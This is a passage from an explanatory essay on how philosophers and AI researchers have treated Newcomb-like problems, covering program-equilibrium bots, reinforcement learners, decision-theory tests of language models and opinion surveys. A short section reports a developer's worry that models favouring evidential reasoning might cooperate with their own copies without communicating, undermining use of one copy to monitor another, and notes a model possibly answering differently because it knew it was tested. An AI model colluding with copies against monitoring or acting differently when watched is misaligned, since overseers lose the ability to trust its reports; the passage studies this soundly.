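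MacAskill and his co-authors answer with a case in which EDT's stakes shrink. You can give $10,000 to a good charity for certain, or forgo it for a probable $20,000. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, and each dollar he gives does as much harm as one of yours does good. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $10,000, twin or no twin. Under EDT, one-boxing would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but with him it is better by only $4,800. (They write as if the twin reverses which theory has more at stake, but $9,600 was already the smaller figure.)

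This shows that EDT doesn't win by definition. It answers the complaint about rigging less well, because they also say that such cases are "few and far between" in a universe with many people, so their scale would still let EDT overrule CDT in nearly every real decision.

The twin also raises the worry that some people may tend to do the opposite of what you do. If the correlation is 1% and EDT has a 1% probability, the people like you must outnumber your opposites by 1,025. Among a million people, a split of 501,000 to 499,000 would be enough. MacAskill and his co-authors think you should expect more people like you unless you have reason to think you are special. An exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If your opposites outnumbered the people like you by enough, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes, and the choice would still depend on distant strangers.

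In an infinite universe, the totals are infinite whatever you do. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore draw ever larger regions around you and compare the expected value of your options inside each. Beyond some size, one-boxing has the higher expected value, however small your probability for EDT, as long as it isn't zero. This is in tension with their abstract, which recommends hedging when your probabilities for the theories "aren't very different". The method also conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They conclude only that the Wager probably holds for anyone who wants to be able to compare most infinite worlds.

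"The Evidentialist's Wager" says that its argument applies "equally well" to someone torn between CDT and FDT. This seems overstated. MacAskill's own example of predictors who go by nationality suggests that FDT may ignore a one-point correlation between two people who merely think alike. FDT could still take exact duplicates into account, but the Wager is plausible mostly because it doesn't need them.

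### How philosophers received the two papers

MacAskill thought of the Wager's central argument, which Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein had each found independently, and Vallinder led the writing. The paper appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a year after "Cheating Death in Damascus". By November 2025, the PhilPapers index listed two works citing the paper: Hayden Wilkinson's "Infinite Aggregation and Risk" (2023) and Calvin Baker's "Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism" (2024). Fanaticism here means letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything, a natural worry about the bottom row of the table. Both titles belong to debates about ethics under uncertainty, not about Newcomb's problem.

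PhilArchive showed four citations of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper in March 2025. Such counts are usually incomplete, but four is low. Schwarz discussed the Monday deal by name in a blog post, *More troublesome sequential choices*, along with a case by Dmitri Gallow in which CDT also seems open to exploitation. In his abstract on PhilArchive, Gallow writes that the consequences "appear damning" but urges caution. He thinks causal decision theorists should use the case to learn when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

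Familiar vocabulary probably helped both papers get through review. Oesterheld and Conitzer write about Dutch books and ratifiability, and they cite Gauthier, Fisher, Meacham, McClennen and Spohn, including the work that Schwarz was annoyed to find missing from the FDT paper. Both papers' conclusions were also easier to accept than FDT's. EDT already had defenders, and an agent who refuses to buy a box loses nothing, whereas FDT requires Fiona to let a blackmailer ruin her. A causal decision theorist can accept the Wager's conclusion without changing her mind about which theory is true.

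*The Journal of Philosophy* had already accepted a paper that defended FDT by name, so unfamiliar vocabulary alone doesn't keep a paper out of philosophy journals. Using familiar vocabulary doesn't guarantee replies, though. Spencer's paper has nearly the same case, terms and conclusion as Oesterheld and Conitzer's, but Rothfus and Solomon both replied to Spencer, and Solomon doesn't cite Oesterheld and Conitzer. Spencer and Wells published their case first, and philosophers may also keep up better with other philosophers' work.

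## Uptake in computer science: programs that read each other and tests of AI systems

Vincent Conitzer, who helped devise the Adversarial Offer, is a computer scientist. His field has a practical use for Newcomb-like problems because programmers can copy the agents they build and predict their behavior. Game theorists have studied programs that read each other since the 1980s. More recently, machine-learning researchers have given the philosophers' cases to learning systems.

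### Choosing a program instead of a move

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each player submits a program to play for her, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses.

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program, now nicknamed CliqueBot, that does well in this game. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and treated it as part of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots form such a pair because both players get 2, and a player who switched to another program would face a defector and get at most 1.

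A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. A player's choice of program causes the other program to receive that code and respond to it. The player is like someone who can make herself a one-boxer before the predictor examines her, which CDT recommends doing. Game theorists could therefore study cooperation between programs without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

Howard's paper also made an argument that does bear on Newcomb's problem, which Hofstadter called superrationality and Anatol Rapoport had made in the 1960s. Howard compared the two players to good students who get the same answer to a sum, 22 years before Yudkowsky's similar comparison to two calculators. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky wrote with five others, quotes Howard's passage. It also quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had imagined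 players exchanging their code before a game but still thought it irrational to cooperate.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

If someone adds a comment to one copy of CliqueBot, the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof, from the Peano axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

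The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each is searching for a proof about the other. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which states that if a set of axioms proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. The same theorem is why the proof-seeking agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the smaller bill.

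Anyone who trusts the axioms will believe "if S has a proof, then S is true" for every statement S. But by Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this implication only when they can also prove S itself.

Call the two programs F₁ and F₂. Let A be "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and B be "F₂ cooperates with F₁".

1. If A has a proof, F₂ finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
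3. Suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A and B each have one, so by steps 1 and 2 both are true.
4. Step 3 follows from the programs' code, so the axioms can prove it: "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B are true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
6. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and they can even use somewhat different axioms.

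Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection might seem just as consistent, since each would then be defecting against a defector. They cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", needs a proof to defect but not to cooperate. It sounds more generous, but two CupodBots defect against each other by the same reasoning, with "defects" in place of "cooperates" in A and B.

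FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot may assume that the Peano axioms are consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because inconsistent axioms would prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

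Barasz and colleagues call their game analogous to Newcomb's problem and name Drescher's book among the works that inspired them. But their result doesn't depend on any of the theories that inspired it, so a logician or game theorist can use it without having an opinion about FDT. FairBot follows a fixed rule, and they prove what happens when two programs follow that rule. It doesn't compare the expected utilities of its options or suppose that a function returns something it can't.

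### Shorter proofs, and simulations

FairBot as described could search for a proof forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gave a version that always finishes, FairBotₖ, which checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if the search fails. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two such programs cooperate once k is large enough. One might have expected them to defect, because cooperation would seem to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which no short proof could contain. The work appeared in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Levine's (2026) *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field, lists how large k must be as an open problem.

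Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" also appeared in 2019, in *Theory and Decision*, the journal that had published Howard's paper. It describes a program that simulates its opponent instead of proving things about it. A program that always simulates its opponent would never finish against a copy of itself, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

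Suppose ε is 0.05. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates outright, and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. The program can be exploited slightly, because it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. A player who submits DefectBot gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10 on average. That is less than the 2 she would get by cooperating, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are still an equilibrium.

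| | Against its copy | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Usually defect |

Oesterheld later showed, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), that his program and a proof-based FairBot can cooperate with each other. This matters because players who never agreed on a design might well submit different programs. Levine writes that Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since worked out which equilibria simulation-based programs can achieve. FairBot also appears in machine learning research, where an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives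 FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem.

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a list of open problems about such programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled one of them, which asked what happens when FairBotₖ (they call it DupocBot) meets CupodBot. Their solution uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBotₖ's code produces CupodBot's code. Any proof that CupodBot cooperates would therefore turn into an equally long proof that FairBotₖ defects. But if FairBotₖ found the first proof, it would cooperate, and the second proof's conclusion would be false. So neither program finds a proof. FairBotₖ then defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default, so the player who submitted CupodBot gets nothing.

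Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs became more common.

### Learning by trial and error

Most modern AI systems learn their decision rules from training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various acts and comes to favor those that earned more reward. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse asked in 2021 what such a learner does when its environment contains a predictor. In their paper, "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments", rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as on the act it takes. "Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection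 In Reinforcement Learning" (2021) generalizes this setting and notes that taking one box is clearly the best strategy when Newcomb's problem is formalized this way.

The learners that Bell and colleagues studied don't find that strategy. They keep a running estimate of the average reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Suppose that such a learner currently takes one box with probability x, and that the predictor reads this policy and fills the opaque box with the same probability. The average rewards are:

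- One box: x × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average whatever x is, so the learner does it more and more often. As x falls, both averages fall. The learner ends up with about $1,000 a round when it could have had $1,000,000. This is the causal decision theorist's calculation with x in place of p, although nobody programmed the learner to follow CDT.

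Bell and colleagues proved that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, which here means that every act the policy ever chooses is a best act given the policy itself. One-boxing isn't ratifiable in this version of Newcomb's problem, because a learner sure to take one box would earn more by taking both. A ratifiable policy always exists, but it may require choosing at random. In Death in Damascus with free travel, the ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. In some other problems, a learner normally can't settle on the ratifiable policy, so it never settles on any policy.

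The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If he could foresee each act, including the occasional experimental ones, one-boxing would earn about $1,000,000 on average and two-boxing about $1,000, so the learner would come to take one box. Trial and error therefore leads to CDT's choices when the prediction depends on the learner's general tendencies and the act varies independently of the prediction, but it doesn't always do so.

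Copies of a language model are in that position when they choose separately, since they have the same tendencies but may still choose differently. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model played against copies of itself, and each player gained 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each question and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. They then trained the model to give answers that beat the group's average more often and the rest less often.

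Suppose that 15 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets 14 cooperators and one defector and scores 0.87 on average, while the defector scores 2. Training therefore favors defection, as it does with any other mixture. If all 16 answers defect, each scores 0, whereas each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

Training changed the model's stated views as well as its play, making it 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory when asked directly. The experimenters designed the study to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't expect developers to train commercial models on problems so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. The result is still good evidence that training in games can change which decision theory a model endorses in the abstract.

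Technical papers do not always report the philosophers' positions fairly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Nozick for Newcomb's problem, then says that followers of CDT and EDT both fail to capture the causal structure of the environment. A causal decision theorist would reply that she does capture that structure and takes both boxes because of it.

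### A test for language models

In 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the current version has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability with questions that have correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right.

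The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores also tended to favor EDT's answers to the attitude questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. With scores now so close to the ceiling, the test can no longer show much about which of the strongest models understands the theories best.

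Anthropic ran the test on its own models and published the results in June 2026 in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. The company wanted to know how future models might behave toward their own copies. Models that favor EDT might cooperate with each other without communicating, which could make it risky to use one copy to monitor another. Anthropic found the same relation between capability and attitude, and both scores also rose when a model used more computation for its answers.

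DTBench scores attitudes only as agreeing with CDT or EDT, and Anthropic's transcripts suggest that this misses something. With Mythos 5 at its highest effort setting, most transcripts mentioned FDT. In 102 of them, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| Mythos 5's view of the case | Transcripts | Chose FDT's answer, as it understood it |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT against CDT | 90 | 90 |
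| FDT agrees with CDT against EDT | 12 | 10 |

Anthropic concluded that its models may be moving toward FDT and agree with EDT only because the two theories agree on most of the questions. The second row matters most because a committed evidentialist would have chosen EDT's answer in all 12 cases. But the sample is small, and no human expert had checked what FDT recommends in those cases. The count also excludes transcripts in which the model didn't reason about FDT.

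One of these transcripts concerns XOR Blackmail, with a $100 million demand and a scandal that would cost $150 million. Mythos 5 worked through the theories and answered that the agent shouldn't pay. It also recognized the case, recalled what Yudkowsky and Soares say about it, and wrote "The expected answer: No." Anthropic acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested might have influenced its answer. The transcript shows that the model can recall and apply the literature, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do with a similar letter during ordinary work, when nobody has presented it with a decision problem.

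Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, followed in September. Its table of contents lists no decision theory evaluation.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 tries when asked directly which theory is correct. Almost no academic decision theorists accept FDT. The models may have picked up the preference from LessWrong writers, who have written a lot about the theory online, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

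### Stated verdicts and actual choices

Different theories can give the same verdict. For *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, a LessWrong writer asked seven models for their personal answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. Nearly all also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, while one declined to give a personal answer. That combination fits FDT, but it also fits an evidentialist who uses the tickle defense only for smoking.

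The writer then changed the $1,000,000 prize to $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. EDT itself recommends this switch, so the post is wrong to suggest that a model that switches wasn't reasoning from principle. With a 99% accurate predictor, one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and both are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. By Lewis's 1979 formula, the predictor would have to be more than 99.95% reliable for EDT to recommend one box. DeepSeek worked out the same threshold. Grok did similar sums and still took one box. The models' reasons are therefore more informative than their verdicts, although a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer.

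The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. After its training in prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi K2.6 said in 18 out of 20 tries that it is irrational to cooperate with one's twin, which it had never said before training. But when the experimenters asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behavior in the same problem, it answered no in all 20 tries, both before and after training. Its written reasoning suggested that thinking about LessWrong's arguments persuaded it that cooperating is rational. Asking only one of these questions would have led to the wrong conclusion about the model's settled view, if it has one.

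Researchers who don't specialize in decision theory can also misdescribe a theory in the tests they write. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies a method for changing a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. One behavior it tests is "one-box-tendency," and its instructions describe two-boxers as skeptical of predictors and eager for immediate rewards. But Lewis's and Joyce's two-boxer trusts the predictor and would get the contents of both boxes at the same time. A model's score may therefore reflect its response to a caricature of two-boxing without showing which theory it accepts.

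Having models play games is more informative. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, including Conitzer, gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, along with a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time, and the much older GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

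Six of the others responded to the score roughly as EDT would recommend. They always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80% but never at higher scores, a pattern that no standard decision theory would recommend.

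Even a consistent evidentialist needs to decide what a similarity score means. Suppose the payoffs are those from the Kimi experiment and the score is the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If the other player otherwise always defects, EDT recommends cooperating when the score is above 50%. If it otherwise always does the opposite, the score has to be above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found models making each of these assumptions, so two models could both follow EDT and still play differently.

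Three of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5, sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The existence of such a score is little evidence that the players are similar. These models' willingness to cooperate may therefore be partly due to the mere mention of similarity, whatever theory they cite when asked to explain their choices.

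## Citations, surveys and meetings

Most of the exchanges over Newcomb-like problems involved the same small group. Citations, opinion surveys and conference programs cover many more people, but they provide less information about anyone's reasons.

### Who cites whom

The table sorts eight works that cite or discuss FDT, as of December 2026, by whether they attack it, build on it or just acknowledge that it exists. Each has a philosopher among its authors or appeared in a philosophy journal.

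| Work | Where it appeared | What it does with FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, 2018 | Blog | Criticizes it |
| MacAskill, 2019 | Online forum | Criticizes it |
| Levinstein and Soares, 2020 | Journal | Defends it |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021 | Journal | Mentions it among theories that refuse their offer |
| MacAskill and colleagues, 2021 | Journal | Mentions it as another rival to CDT |
| Schwarz, 2022 | Blog | Groups it with Fisher's and Meacham's theories |
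| Fusco, 2023 | Journal | Lists an FDT paper in a footnote |
| Kocurek, 2024 | Conference proceedings | Tries to repair it, but doesn't accept it |

Both detailed criticisms appeared online. Of the four journal articles, one defends FDT at length and three mention it in passing. The eight works are a sample, so they can't show how often philosophers cite FDT. A count from journals alone would leave out Schwarz's and MacAskill's posts, which most later critics rely on.

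The earlier theories get less attention. Levinstein and Soares refer readers to Dai's UDT post in a footnote. Kocurek cites Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper, but only to explain that FDT began as a theory for artificial agents.

Alignment writers cite philosophers much more than philosophers cite them. From the beginning, they took both their cases and the theories they wanted to replace from philosophy. They were slower to credit philosophers who had reached similar theories first, a complaint Schwarz made about the FDT paper.

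### How many people take one box?

Nozick wrote in 1969 that the people he asked about Newcomb's problem seemed "to divide almost evenly", and that each half thought the other was being silly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* cites this remark alongside the more rigorous PhilPapers Survey, which found a similar divide. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the survey in 2009 and again in 2020. LessWrong has asked its readers the same question.

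The 2009 and 2012 figures below come from the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*. The 2020 figures come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results* and, for decision theorists, from *2020 PhilPapers Survey results*, an analysis by a LessWrong contributor. The last column leaves out respondents who didn't choose a side.

| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who chose |
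|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 60% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 70% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 47% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 10% |
| LessWrong readers, 2013 | 1,637 | 63.3% | 7.3% | 10% |

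Decision theorists favored two-boxing by about 3.5 to 1 in 2020, whereas LessWrong readers had earlier favored one-boxing by about 9 to 1. No plausible correction would eliminate a gap that large, but most of the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

The surveys that put one-boxing among philosophers at 21% in 2009 and 31% in 2020 are not directly comparable, because they counted people differently. The 2009 figure includes everyone who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. The 2020 figure leaves out 714 such people, or 40% of those who took the survey. With them included, 19% took one box in 2020 and 23% took two. The 2020 survey also covered many more departments and let people endorse more than one answer.

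*2020 PhilPapers Survey results* tries to get around this by looking only at departments like those surveyed in 2009. It concludes that decision theorists seem to have moved further toward two-boxing, from 61% to 73%. But that is 19 people out of 31 in the first survey and 16 out of 22 in the second. If two or three of the 22 had answered differently, there would have been no change to explain. (The post also prints the two-boxers' lead among the 48 decision theorists as 58 points. It should be 52.)

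In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls on Newcomb's problem they could find. According to a reader's summary under *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, professional philosophers usually favored two boxes by a substantial majority, and most other groups leaned toward one. The largest polls came closest to an even split. LessWrong's own surveys and some polls of similar people were exceptions, overwhelmingly favoring one box.

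Another reader doubted that combining such polls would reveal much, because people's answers depend on how the question describes the predictor. This reader thought that many two-boxers are really saying they could fool the predictor. That may be true of some members of the public, but a reply pointed out that academic decision theorists know the agent can't expect to do this, and that Joyce, for one, agrees that a causal decision theorist would want to turn herself into a one-boxer beforehand. She would have no reason to want that if she thought the predictor was easy to trick.

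The opposite misunderstanding may be more common among one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies of people without philosophical training. Most participants took one box in the first study, as in earlier studies, but most took both in the second. The paper attributes the difference to the second study's better controls for belief in backwards causation, the idea that choosing now can change what the predictor did earlier. Someone who believes this can take one box and still be following CDT, because she thinks her choice can affect the earlier prediction. So a one-boxing majority in a poll doesn't show that most people agree with EDT or FDT.

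### Why LessWrong differs so much

*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* was written by a one-boxer who worried about disagreeing with the experts. The post tests one flattering explanation, that LessWrong readers are hedging. One-boxing could gain them $1,000,000 and costs at most $1,000, so even someone who thinks CDT is probably right might take one box to be safe. But people who are already confident in one-boxing have little need to hedge, and in a poll on the forum, 77% of respondents were at least 80% confident in it and a majority were at least 99% confident.

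The post next suggests that LessWrong readers have seen arguments that philosophy students haven't, such as the work on programs that read each other's source code. The author expected this material to move some new graduate students toward one-boxing, but not enough to turn a clear two-boxing majority into a 9-to-1 majority for one-boxing. The post also says that several philosophers had called TDT's central device, causal models with nodes for logical uncertainty, a meaningful contribution. So philosophers could value the group's technical work without endorsing one-boxing.

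The remaining explanation is what people on the forum had read. Almost every LessWrong post on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or taken it for granted. A commenter attributed the difference to Yudkowsky, who had argued forcefully for one-boxing, whereas most philosophers hadn't learned of the problem through him. Philosophy has a similar pattern in the other direction. In 2009, undergraduates were split about evenly, faculty favored two-boxing, and specialists favored it by a wider margin. Training may have persuaded them, or people who found two-boxing convincing may have been more likely to stay in the field. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations or show which group is right.

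### A week in Cambridge, and what followed

The two groups sometimes met. In May 2015, Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy hosted a week-long conference on agents who can predict their own choices. The faculty organized it with MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research center, according to CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*. The local organizers were Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. MIRI helped pay for the event, as did the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, which both support academic philosophy.

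The program gave philosophers an early look at most of what was new in the alignment group's work. MIRI (2015) lists these talks, among others:

- Patrick LaVictoire spoke on the logic behind programs such as FairBot.
- Vladimir Slepnev, who had shown that two FairBots cooperate, spoke on decisions based on logical counterfactuals.
- Benja Fallenstein spoke on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose choices it can't work out in advance.
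- Stuart Armstrong of Oxford spoke on how to make decisions when you don't know which of several observers you are.

The meeting's influence is harder to trace. Two years later, Soares and Levinstein built one of their main arguments against CDT on Ahmed's case of the unpredictable coin, in a paper they presented to philosophers at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. But Ahmed had published the case in 2014, so they could have found it without meeting him. Ahmed and Price had also both defended evidential reasoning in print, so the philosophers who brought MIRI to Cambridge already thought CDT was mistaken and were not the two-boxers MIRI most needed to persuade.

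Price did more than most philosophers to connect the two subjects. He co-founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, and from 2016 to 2021 he was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI, according to the centre's page *Huw Price*. He also organized a series of workshops on decision theory and AI with Stephan Hartmann of Munich and Yang Liu of Cambridge. CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim of the first workshop, in 2017, as bringing "the expertise of decision theory to bear" on making AI beneficial.

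These workshops drew well-known people. ISPR's *Call* (2017) lists ten speakers, including the computer scientist Joe Halpern and Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind. Spohn was invited to the second workshop, in 2018, and Joyce is on the list for the third. None of the announced speakers or organizers of the three workshops gave MIRI as an affiliation. The subject had also broadened. The organizers of the second workshop, *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to connect decision theory with quantum information theory, causal inference and the analysis of social networks. Philosophers were now combining work on decision theory and AI, but mostly without the people who had started doing so because of Newcomb's problem.

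The series led to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) introduce it in *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* by saying that AI is likely to be among the biggest technological revolutions in history. By then philosophers could write about AI and decision theory together without having to justify it, but they didn't have to discuss FDT.

### What the participants blame

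The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves couldn't tell whether the new theories were real competitors. In a podcast interview, she said this was because nobody had written up FDT, TDT or UDT with the precision and rigor of the literature on CDT and EDT.

This is a fair description of TDT and UDT. FDT at least has a formula, but nobody can say in general how to draw the graph it requires. A lack of rigor doesn't always deter philosophers, though. CDT began as a suggestion in a letter from Stalnaker to Lewis, and within ten years several philosophers had turned it into a precise theory because they already thought the idea was right. Few philosophers have thought that about FDT.

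Wei Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that MIRI had perhaps "mispositioned" FDT by presenting it as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have been more interested if MIRI had said that this line of thinking exposes a whole set of new problems where there had been one big one. He wasn't sure himself that UDT was on the right track.

One of the problems on his list shows what he had in mind. Suppose that 95% of a population follows TDT and 5% follows CDT. Nobody can tell who is who. Chance pairs people up for a single prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The followers of TDT cooperate, because they will probably meet someone who reasons as they do. On average:

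- A follower of TDT gets 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.90
- A follower of CDT gets 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.90

If the followers of TDT all defected, they would get only 1 each, so by their own standard they are right to cooperate. But the causal decision theorists among them end up richer, and can now ask the TDT followers, "Why aren't you rich?" Dai listed this as an open question. A philosopher could work on it without accepting any of the new theories, whereas readers of the FDT paper had to change their minds about Newcomb's problem, blackmail and the hitchhiker all at once to accept its conclusions.

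Dai also asked how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about their correlations with other people. And he asked what to do about selfish preferences, which most people have but UDT can't represent.

Dai's approach might not have worked. Oesterheld and Conitzer offered philosophers a puzzle about CDT without asking them to accept a new theory, but few of them cited it.

MIRI's staff accepted part of the blame. In the 2019 discussion with Shlegeris, Bensinger wrote that MIRI "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers" and had too many other priorities to put in the effort he would have liked. This fits the record. MIRI co-organized one conference with philosophers, and one of its researchers co-wrote one paper that a philosophy journal accepted, which is much less than a research group would normally do if it wanted to persuade a profession.

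Shlegeris put more of the blame on philosophers. He thought they were often ineffective at answering the questions he cared about, and that they differed from him on basic matters such as functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. If that explained the dispute, decision theorists ought to be unusually reluctant to identify a person with a pattern of information. The 2020 survey points the other way, although the numbers are tiny:

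| | Decision theorists | All philosophers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| A person's identity over time is psychological | 67% (of 18) | 44% |
| Having your brain replaced by a digital emulation is survival | 42% (of 12) | 27% |
| Having your brain replaced by a digital emulation is death | 8% (of 12) | 54% |

The LessWrong contributor who analyzed the survey noticed that this also casts doubt on a popular diagnosis on the alignment side, that two-boxers identify with their bodies and one-boxers with their algorithms. Either the diagnosis is wrong, the contributor wrote, or decision theorists haven't fully worked out what their view of identity implies. The first seems more likely, because someone can believe that she would survive as a computer program and still deny that she controls what a second copy of the program does.

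### Does any academic decision theorist accept FDT?

Omnizoid's essay of June 2026, once corrected about Levinstein, put the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at zero.

A LessWrong reader objected that omnizoid's idea of a relevant expert was out of date. They said that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work at AI companies or at research organizations outside universities, and that "a significant chunk of them accept some flavor of FDT". Joe Carlsmith, for example, was at the funder Open Philanthropy when he questioned MIRI's researchers about FDT, and he has argued that the twin prisoner's dilemma shows something wrong with CDT. But rejecting CDT isn't the same as accepting FDT, and the reader named nobody who accepts it.

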